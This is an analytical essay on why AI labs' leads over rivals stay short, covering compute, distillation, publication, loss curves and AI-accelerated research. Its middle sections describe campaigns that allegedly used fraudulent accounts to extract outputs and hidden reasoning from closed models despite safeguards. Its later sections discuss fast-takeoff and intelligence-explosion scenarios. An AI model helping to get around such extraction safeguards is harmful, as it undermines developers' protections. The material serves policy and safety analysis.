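Meta released two mixture-of-experts models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, on about the same day in April 2025. Scout took nearly twice as much compute as Maverick but scored 2.5 points lower. Both models use 17 billion parameters for each token, but Scout has 109 billion in total and Maverick has 400 billion. If compute were calculated from total parameters, as Mertens and colleagues appear to have done for DeepSeek-V3, Maverick would have taken twice as much as Scout. Whether compute or technique explains Maverick's higher score therefore depends on which parameters are counted.

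Comparing Scout with DeepSeek-V3 avoids most of this difficulty. Scout took slightly more compute than V3 and came out three months after V3's first version, but scored nearly three points lower. Meta's much larger Llama 4 Behemoth didn't clearly beat the best models from other labs either, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Meta had plenty of compute, so a shortage of it probably doesn't explain the company's weak results that spring.

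#### How much does compute add when technique stays the same?

Picking out cases where compute and rank disagree understates the importance of compute. Llama 3.1 is a better test because Meta trained all three sizes with similar methods and released them on the same day. Scores rose with compute, from 115.4 for the 8-billion-parameter model to 125.5 for the 70-billion one and 129.0 for the 405-billion one.

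Extra compute brought modest returns for the largest models, though. Meta used about five times as much compute for its 405-billion-parameter model as for its 70-billion one and gained 3.5 points. Less than five months later it released Llama 3.3, another 70-billion model, which used about the same compute as the earlier 70-billion model and scored two points higher than it. Better technique thus gave Meta more than half the gain that a fivefold increase in compute had.

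Better technique can substitute for a lot of compute. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 scored four points higher than the December 2024 original, with the same estimated training compute. If the Llama models are a fair guide, Meta would have needed about six times as much compute for the same gain.

### Does better technique also require compute?

These comparisons include only the compute for training the final model, but labs use much more to find out what works. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and was on course to spend about $9 billion in 2025. It roughly estimates that GPT-4.5's final training run cost $200 million to $500 million, or 4% to 10% of the 2024 total. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, but more to develop it, because it ran more experiments.

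Some of what looks like an advantage in technique may be an advantage in compute. A lab with more chips can try more ideas and try them in larger models, where improvements that depend on scale are easier to notice. It can also train a large teacher model and use its output to improve a small one. Epoch AI notes that it isn't clear whether the teacher's compute should count towards the small model's total. Counting it would make some small models look much less efficient.

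Research budgets can't fully explain the differences between labs. DeepSeek matched GPT-4.5 with far fewer resources than OpenAI, though it could learn from other labs' published methods and models. A large budget probably helps the first lab to find a method more than it helps the labs that follow.

The leading labs' budgets may also be too similar to give any of them a lasting lead. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If compute grew in line with spending, the ratio of Anthropic's compute to OpenAI's would rise by a factor of 1.33 each year, which is equivalent to a lead of about six weeks by the lead-time formula.

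Reasoning training shows how a new technique can make compute less important for a while. Most labs had been using about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, so they could greatly increase the compute for reasoning training without noticeably increasing the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would rise from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. After that, tripling post-training compute would double the total, and a lab with more chips would again have the advantage. For this reason, Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that OpenAI would use more compute for GPT-6 than for GPT-5.

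## Why do rivals catch up within months?

A lead can be short because the method behind it is weak, as with most small architectural changes, or because a strong method spreads quickly, as with reasoning training. Reasoning training improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in compute would have, yet Google DeepMind passed o1 in three and a half months.

Rivals learn methods from published papers, open-weight models and staff who change jobs, and just knowing that a method works helps them reproduce it. Labs also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation probably helps labs that are short of compute the most, though researchers disagree about how much it helps.

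A gap can also seem to close when nothing has leaked. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that if a test has a maximum score, the lab with more compute gets near it first and then barely improves, so a slower rival closes the gap in points just by continuing to grow. This may explain why several companies score almost the same on an old benchmark, but not how Google DeepMind passed o1. The problem also affects the ECI less, because Epoch AI keeps adding new benchmarks.

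### Which channels help followers more than leaders?

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho tests each way rivals might catch up by asking whether it helps the follower more than the leader, because otherwise the gap doesn't narrow. If one lab has ten times as much compute as another and both learn a method that triples efficiency, the first still has ten times as much effective compute. A tenfold gap is realistic, since in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai (or Zhipu), combined.

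Publication doesn't clearly narrow the gap between labs. DeepSeek published GRPO and latent attention, so OpenAI and Google could use them too, while OpenAI didn't explain how it had trained o1. Closed labs may learn more from open labs than open labs learn from them. Closed labs also gain more from any improvement whose benefit grows with model size, because they train larger models.

Staff take unpublished knowledge with them when they move to or from the leading labs. Some researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral, while others leave universities for the richest labs. Higher pay helps the leaders recruit. Ho estimates that a junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. But Stanford's AI Index found that the migration of researchers to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's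 AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). This decline leaves US labs with less talent, though it also reduces the number of people who might later take US methods home.

Open-weight models help small developers most, since these developers can build on a strong model without paying to pretrain one. But richer labs can use them too. The US lab Thinking Machines reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling (Tom's Hardware, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026). Because the leading labs keep their weights closed, open-weight models don't directly give followers the newest capabilities.

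Knowing that something is possible helps followers, because the leader has already taken the risk of finding out. When Google DeepMind unveiled AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outsiders knew only the broad outline of its design. Within seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored 80% on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Ho has also heard a rumour that Anthropic reproduced a reasoning model about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. If this is true, working out the basic method took Anthropic only a small part of the five months between that announcement and the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

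Knowing that a rival's approach works can change what a company builds. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source who said that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars.

Final training runs take up only a small part of OpenAI's research compute, so a follower that knows what works could in principle avoid most of the cost of research. But MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. Even a lab that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

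Followers can save on data too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese labs to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. Frontier labs pay a premium for new datasets and reinforcement learning practice problems, but suppliers often sell the same material for far less a few months later.

Ho doubts that copying methods can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. But a rival with nearly as much compute as the leader can catch up by adopting the same method, even if it gains no more from it than the leader does. This is the most likely reason OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind and Anthropic was so short.

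### How much can distillation transfer?

Distillation originally meant training a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. Customers of a closed model usually can't see those probabilities, so a lab that wants to learn from a rival's closed model sends it many prompts, collects the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to reproduce that text.

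DeepSeek tested how well this works when it released R1. It trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on 800,000 examples (about 4 billion tokens), most of them showing R1's reasoning. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
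| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Training small models on R1's outputs worked much better than reinforcement learning alone, which brought a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to only 47% on the AIME. But the smaller the model, the further it fell short of R1. The smallest kept most of R1's score on MATH but less than half of its score on GPQA, probably because doctoral-level science requires more knowledge than a model of that size can hold.

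Very few examples can be enough to get a model to reason. In the 2025 s1 project, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 problems with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. The resulting model beat o1-preview on competition mathematics. A thousand examples can't teach much mathematics, so the Qwen model must already have had most of the ability.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) shows that training on other models' reasoning can help a small model much more on easy problems than on hard ones. The student was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and the teachers were models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The student solved 3% of GSM8K's school math problems after training on questions and bare answers, and 52% to 55% after training on the teachers' reasoning. On the harder MATH problems, it solved 11% with bare answers and 12% to 16% with reasoning.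 Much of the gain on GSM8K may therefore come from learning to write out steps at all, because training on bare answers teaches a model to skip them.

Ho looked at two broader cases to estimate how much distillation helps across many abilities. Ai2's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of the training recipe, so it reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they were distilled from, but people who compared GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on questions that require a lot of knowledge.

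Ho tentatively concludes that distillation cuts a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. If it reduced the gap to threefold, the follower would be about five months behind instead of 11, according to the lead-time formula.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, reached a similar answer. It estimates that the top US labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, which should put them 13 months ahead. It also estimates that distillation lets the Chinese labs close about six and a half months of that gap. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The lead-time formula gives nearly the same conversions between compute and months, but it also relies on past trends to make them, so it isn't independent support.

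IFP's figure for distillation is also almost exactly the size needed to explain why Chinese models are six or seven months behind rather than 13. However, cheaper data, published methods and efficient engineering must account for some of the difference.

### What did Anthropic accuse three Chinese labs of doing?

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through network addresses and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

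By Anthropic's account, followers can react quickly to a new model. When it released one during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

The three companies had not responded to requests for comment when Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* was published. In July, Moonshot denied that it had created Kimi K3 through distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. At a meeting with the US Commerce Department that month, Chinese officials instead defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against cases of intellectual-property theft, according to a US official quoted in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The report adds that distillation isn't illegal.

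Anthropic couldn't say precisely how much the labs had gained. Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the Olmo models at Ai2, made rough estimates in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter. The other two labs may have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That would be at least seven times the 20 billion tokens in one of Olmo 3's fine-tuning datasets, and enough to improve a model noticeably.

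The alleged campaigns grew. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

### Could Chinese labs do without distillation?

Beren Millidge, who uses distillation in his work at the AI company Zyphra, thinks the importance of distillation is exaggerated. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026), he argues that copied reasoning mainly gives a model a starting point, and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning afterwards. There, a model has to learn from its own attempts, so a rival's outputs are of little use as examples. R1-Zero showed that a lab can skip the copied examples. Millidge adds that US labs buy worked solutions from human experts, and that Chinese labs could do the same at a higher price.

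Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation is becoming less important as reinforcement learning grows, though it still helps a lab enter a field where it has little data of its own. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Olmo's developers had trouble improving their recipe with stronger teachers, and a smaller model sometimes worked better.

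The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, takes the opposite view in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). It argues that competitive, technically skilled companies wouldn't run such large and elaborate distillation campaigns if they gained little from them. These companies can also use a US model to grade their own model's attempts during reinforcement learning, which Millidge doesn't account for. And once one Chinese lab has absorbed a capability and released its model's weights, the others can learn from that model instead of a US one.

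Directly measuring the effect of the copied data would require training the same large model twice, once with it and once without. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders don't have the data.

Both sides could be partly right. A lab might eventually catch up in a new field without distillation, but distillation may still save it months, which would shorten the leader's lead.

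### Is catching up the same as moving the frontier?

A lab that is catching up is trying to reach a capability that already exists, and it usually needs less compute than the first lab did. It can learn from the leader's model and knows that the goal is achievable. The leader is trying to reach a capability that nobody has, so it has no better model to copy. Followers can therefore improve their training efficiency much faster than the leader can.

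*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tries to measure the first kind. It comes from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For each of several scores on Artificial Analysis's index, it finds the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to the decline in compute. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The post's central guess, which also takes other research into account, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

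In one case, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall 40-fold in a year.

The range is so wide because the method is fragile. At individual score levels, the estimates ran from 2-fold to nearly 30,000-fold a year. As with Grok 4 and GPT-5, progress can look much too fast when the first model to reach a level is inefficient. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached Grok 3's level about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute. One commenter suspected that a few inefficient models like Grok 3 explained the whole result. The post's author reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The median stayed at 16-fold and the average fell to 44-fold, and the commenter withdrew the objection.

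Newer models may also have had more training aimed at the benchmarks, and the estimate ignores the extra compute that reasoning models use to answer. Both would make catching up look easier than it is.

A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would match the leader's current model in about six months, according to the lead-time formula, if its compute grew 4.1-fold and its methods improved 20-fold each year. It would need 13 months if its methods improved 2-fold a year, and about four months if they improved 200-fold. The lab wouldn't necessarily overtake the leader at any of these rates, because its methods can't keep improving that fast once it has caught up and has nobody left to copy.

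In July 2026, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would not distil other firms' models. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation could at best keep closing the gap with the leaders and would make it hard to surpass them. Another report said he wanted to avoid angering the White House. Lambert doesn't think the limit is absolute, since a student model can outdo its teacher with good data and further training. For example, he believes Anthropic distilled Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for a time its best model, from a larger Opus model.

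### Did the restrictions of autumn 2026 widen the gap?

If distillation is worth six months to Chinese labs, cutting it off should eventually put them much further behind. US companies tried to cut it off in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic already hid their models' full reasoning from customers, but outsiders had found ways to recover it. On 12 October, Anthropic said distillers were extracting 90% to 99% less reasoning because of new safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported that automated attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request had succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, but 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

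These figures measure how much reasoning leaks, not how much worse a rival's next model will be. To study the effect on a rival's model, OpenAI trained two copies of one student model on programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy saw the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other saw only what customers see, including summaries of the reasoning. The first copy usually did better at the start. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) explains that after further training with reinforcement learning, the first copy was ahead only when it could use the most compute tested, and was behind with less. This fits Millidge's view that later training matters more than the starting examples.

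Much of what a model does also remains visible. Programmers who use Claude can see the code it writes and the tools it calls, and a lab can check copied code by running tests. Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around its safeguards. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* adds these measures might cost Anthropic 5% to 7% of its revenue, so it has a reason not to tighten them indefinitely.

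So far there is little sign that the gap has widened much. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* projects a gap of up to nine months if the defences slow Chinese labs further, compared with three to six months in September, but it doesn't explain the calculation. By Raschka's method, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about a month closer to the leaders when it was released in early November than Kimi K3 had been in the summer. But Moonshot must have done most of the work on K3.1 Pro before the new defences took effect, so the models of 2027 will be a better test.

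Even if the gap does grow, it will be hard to say why, because Chinese labs were losing access to chips at the same time. The United States tightened its rules on renting out chips in Asian data centres, and on 16 November it announced further limits on sales to China. Z.ai reportedly delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips. Anthropic also accused Z.ai of trying to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3. If Z.ai's next model disappoints, the reason could be the loss of access to either chips or Claude.

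The two restrictions also affect each other. A student model's ability depends on how many of the teacher's outputs a lab can collect and how much compute it has for training, as Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out. A lab with fewer chips can make less use of the data it has copied, and if it can copy less data, it needs more chips to generate its own. The combined effect of the restrictions could therefore be larger than the sum of their separate effects, in which case there would be no single correct way to divide it between them.

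Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November with a record score, which would have widened the gap even if Chinese labs had lost nothing. Artificial Analysis had also recently changed its index, which lowered Chinese models' relative scores.

ByteDance may offer a cleaner comparison, because it gave up distillation in July, before the autumn's chip restrictions. Zhang acknowledged that the decision was causing the company to fall behind but didn't say by how much.

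## Could a future method give one lab a lasting lead?

A future method could still give one lab a lasting lead. There have been too few real tests since 2023 to rule it out. Progress sped up sharply in 2026, partly because AI systems now help develop their successors. But OpenAI and Anthropic both sped up, and neither has released a model far ahead of the other's.

### What did Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about?

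In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, predicted that AI would transform the world quickly but without a sudden jump. He defined a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even that would be much faster than ordinary growth, at which output takes more than 20 years to double.

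Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build, so it comes first. Before anyone builds an AI that can transform the economy, someone will build one that is merely very useful, and it will attract investment and competitors. Companies competing hard for improvements should make most of them in small steps, which leaves no huge gain for one lab to make.

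Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, debated this with Christiano in a written exchange published in late 2021. He thought a key insight could suddenly make a large difference. The usual argument compares humans with chimpanzees. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains and have much the same structure, yet only humans have reached the Moon. If AI has a similar threshold, the first lab to cross it could be far ahead before its rivals understood why.

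Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for technology, so they were much worse at it than their brains might have allowed. AI developers constantly select for usefulness and should notice such a large gain earlier.

### Whose expectations fit the record?

Christiano's view fits the short leads better. It also fits the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements since May 2024 have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup. The average improvement made training only about 4% faster.

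Individual gains have sometimes been larger than he suggests. Reasoning training brought a roughly tenfold gain within months. Epoch AI found that three of its four capability measures accelerated, which it linked to reasoning models. The fourth, based on the programming test WeirdML, rose in a straight line, perhaps because the test allows models only five attempts and no outside tools.

In 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky also forecast whether an AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. Christiano gave it about an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level scores in July 2025, two days apart. Progress was faster than Christiano expected, but neither lab was alone in reaching that level.

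The transformer fits parts of both views. It was a single insight, but its advantage over the LSTM grew gradually with compute. Forethought cites estimates that the advantage was 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP, 28-fold at 10¹⁷ and 91-fold at the scale of the first transformers in 2017. Google published the design, so it didn't gain a lasting lead.

None of this settles the main dispute. Yudkowsky's view allows years of steady progress and close competition before a threshold, so the record to date fits his view about as well as Christiano's. Christiano's economic test hasn't happened yet, since world output hasn't come close to doubling in four years. If AI improves enormously before any such doubling, that would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

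### Do short leads so far rule out a long one later?

Reasoning training is the only method on record that was clearly worth about a tenfold increase in compute and that its first developer kept secret, so we have only one test of whether such methods give their inventors a lasting lead. If they did so 30% of the time, we would still have a 70% chance of seeing no lasting lead in one test and a 34% chance of seeing none in three.

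A lab can also accumulate secrets. One secret 1.5-fold gain gives a lead of about two months by the lead-time formula. Five such gains would multiply to 7.6-fold, a lead of nearly ten months, if their effects didn't overlap. But they probably would overlap, and rivals have their own secrets. A lab's lead grows only if it keeps finding more than its rivals or keeps its findings secret for longer.

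Outsiders would struggle to see this happening. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR, which had evaluated its models for years, study how fast the company was progressing. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could accelerate other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic evidently believes it knows something useful that at least some developers don't, though it might be wrong about what OpenAI or Google DeepMind already knows.

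### What do the 2026 loss records show?

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a record of pretraining loss in late 2026, which gives a rare view of progress inside the labs. OpenAI reports its figures as log-perplexity, another name for the average loss per token. If p_i is the probability that a model gave to the correct token i, then over n tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) Σ ln p_i

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

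A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A model that alternated between giving the correct token an 80% and a 20% probability would have a perplexity of 2.5, about the same as GPT-4.

The table combines figures from OpenAI, Kaplan's comparison as reported by IT之家, and a score that Microsoft released. They all measure how well a model predicts OpenAI's internal code. The last column is Anthropic's version of the ECI.

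| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Not given |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Not given |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | Not given |
| OpenAI's model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | Not given |

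Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed, because the gains came from reinforcement learning. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and had improved greatly by GPT-6.2.

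OpenAI describes the change in 2026 as a steep acceleration. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each further cut in loss takes more compute than the one before.

Pachocki thinks this could go much further. OpenAI's models began producing important mathematical results only after log-perplexity fell to about 0.76, and he considers a similar burst of discoveries about pretraining conceivable as soon as 2027. He expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. The mathematics results show that a steady fall in log-perplexity can bring a sudden change in what a model can do, but OpenAI was improving its other training at the same time, so lower log-perplexity may not be the only cause.

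The measurement has weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out data. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is. A model trained on more code would also do better on this test without improving as much elsewhere.

### How much of the acceleration is compute?

OpenAI attributes most of the 2026 acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. It doesn't say how much came from research and how much from compute.

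OpenAI's earlier models provide a rough check. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI used ten times as much compute for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and log-perplexity fell by 0.028, to 0.876. Reaching 0.76 requires a further fall of 0.116, about four times as large. If every tenfold increase in compute brought the same improvement, OpenAI would have needed more than 10,000 times GPT-4.5's compute.

The compute estimates are uncertain, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4.5 badly. But even if OpenAI used only three times as much compute for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, reaching 0.76 by compute alone would have taken nearly 100 times GPT-4.5's total, or close to 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. According to an estimate in Transformer, even a run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs at least 200,000 GPUs. Unless the measurement is misleading, better methods or data must account for much of the fall.

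Some of a future burst of progress could come from a delayed increase in scale. According to Transformer, the growth of pretraining paused because the labs ran short of chips and found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Once new data centres opened, OpenAI could catch up on several years of postponed growth. The burst would end when the labs had used up the extra capacity.

The evidence against a compute explanation is stronger for Anthropic. METR saw the company's internal compute figures and was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused its acceleration. Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic used less than 10²⁶ FLOP for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, and far less for many of them. That limit is about a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5, although the largest Claude models may have exceeded it.

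### Do rivals share the speed-up?

If every leading lab speeds up together, AI progresses faster but no lab gains a lead. The loss curves can't show directly who is ahead. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, set Anthropic's curve beside OpenAI's, and loss falls over time in both. But Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

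Microsoft's MAI-2 Base is an exception, because Microsoft tested it on OpenAI's data and with the same method of splitting text into tokens. It scored about the same as the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so at least one other company has moved well past GPT-4.5. But Microsoft is a close partner of OpenAI, so this is weak evidence of how quickly an independent rival would reach that level.

Index scores give better evidence. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, so the company made about two years of its earlier progress in one. OpenAI must have sped up too, because it began the year only a few points ahead and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2 in November. If OpenAI had started level and kept to the old pace, it would now be about a year behind.

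Progress at the public frontier has also sped up somewhat. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose from 150 in August 2025 to 174 fifteen months later, or about 19 points a year, compared with 14 earlier. The change looks bigger when unreleased models are included. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and METR included them in its estimate. OpenAI's loss graph also includes an internal model that is better than GPT-6.2 Astra. The tie therefore covers only released models.

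Anthropic may have had a private lead with its Mythos model in early 2026. Dario Amodei later put the lead at several months and wrote that holding the model back from February to June had probably given up much of it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which quotes him, is sceptical of Anthropic's accounts of its own restraint because outsiders can't check them.

### Could AI research assistants turn a short lead into a long one?

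The lead-time formula's assumption of equal growth could fail if AI speeds up AI research, because the lab with the best model would also have the best tool for that research.

METR found signs of such feedback at Anthropic. It had 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviewed about 15 staff. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its conclusions at length:

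- Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.
- AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up by October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.
- AI systems were mainly helping human researchers, and there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.
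- METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, because its view had changed several times as it received more data.

Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so METR's access didn't remove the uncertainty.

Anthropic's own figures also support this. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August and took some part in more than 90% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Staff who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

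Twelve times the productivity can be consistent with twice the progress, because a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish, and AI assistance doesn't supply more chips. People may also misjudge how much faster they work. METR (2026) had warned in July that self-reported gains are hard to interpret and that the amount of code written is a poor guide to research output. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa argues, in one of METR's *Notes*, that under standard economic assumptions this increase implies individual researchers had become more than twice as productive.

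AI has done less well in direct tests of its research ability. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on an advanced entry in the NanoGPT speedrun. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster, while the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. Each 1% improvement took human contributors about $2,500 worth of work, so the best models were at most slightly more cost-effective than people, and only for small gains. These results are from July, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger.

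Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks exaggerate progress on real work. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than well-known forecasts implied. If Naam is right, AI may speed up the well-specified parts of research much more than the rest. But Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

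#### Why the same lead could matter more

Feedback can make a lead more powerful without making it longer. Suppose two labs follow the same path three months apart. If both improve by 14 ECI points a year, the leader is 3.5 points ahead. If both speed up to 28 points a year, it is 7 points ahead, and at 56 points a year it is 14 ahead, not far below GPT-4's widest lead. The follower still needs only three months to reach the leader's current level, but the leader can do far more in the meantime.

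A lead measured in months grows too, but only if the leader's research speeds up more than its rival's does at the same stage. That could happen if the leader has more compute, if it lets AI do more of the research, or if a rival spends time on safety. Anthropic says it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable, and it has delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. A lab that was a year ahead could lose two months and stay well ahead, but two months is most of the lead that a lab level with its main rival could hope for.

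### Would a software intelligence explosion favour one lab?

A software intelligence explosion is an extreme case of this feedback, in which AI improves AI software so quickly that capability rises rapidly even with total compute fixed. A lab that started one a few weeks early might be far ahead by the time its rivals followed.

Whether this can happen depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose AI does all the research, and software that is twice as efficient lets a lab run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Progress accelerates if doubling the total research done so far more than doubles efficiency, because each further doubling then takes less time than the last. If efficiency less than doubles, progress slows. This simple model omits experiments, which also need compute and could limit the pace of progress.

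Compute grew throughout the period, so past progress is an imperfect guide to how quickly research gets harder. Most measured gains in training efficiency came from improvements that are worth more in larger runs. Forethought cites an estimate that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew. If every run had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been only 155-fold. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven, and nearly all of that smaller gain would have come from the switch to transformers.

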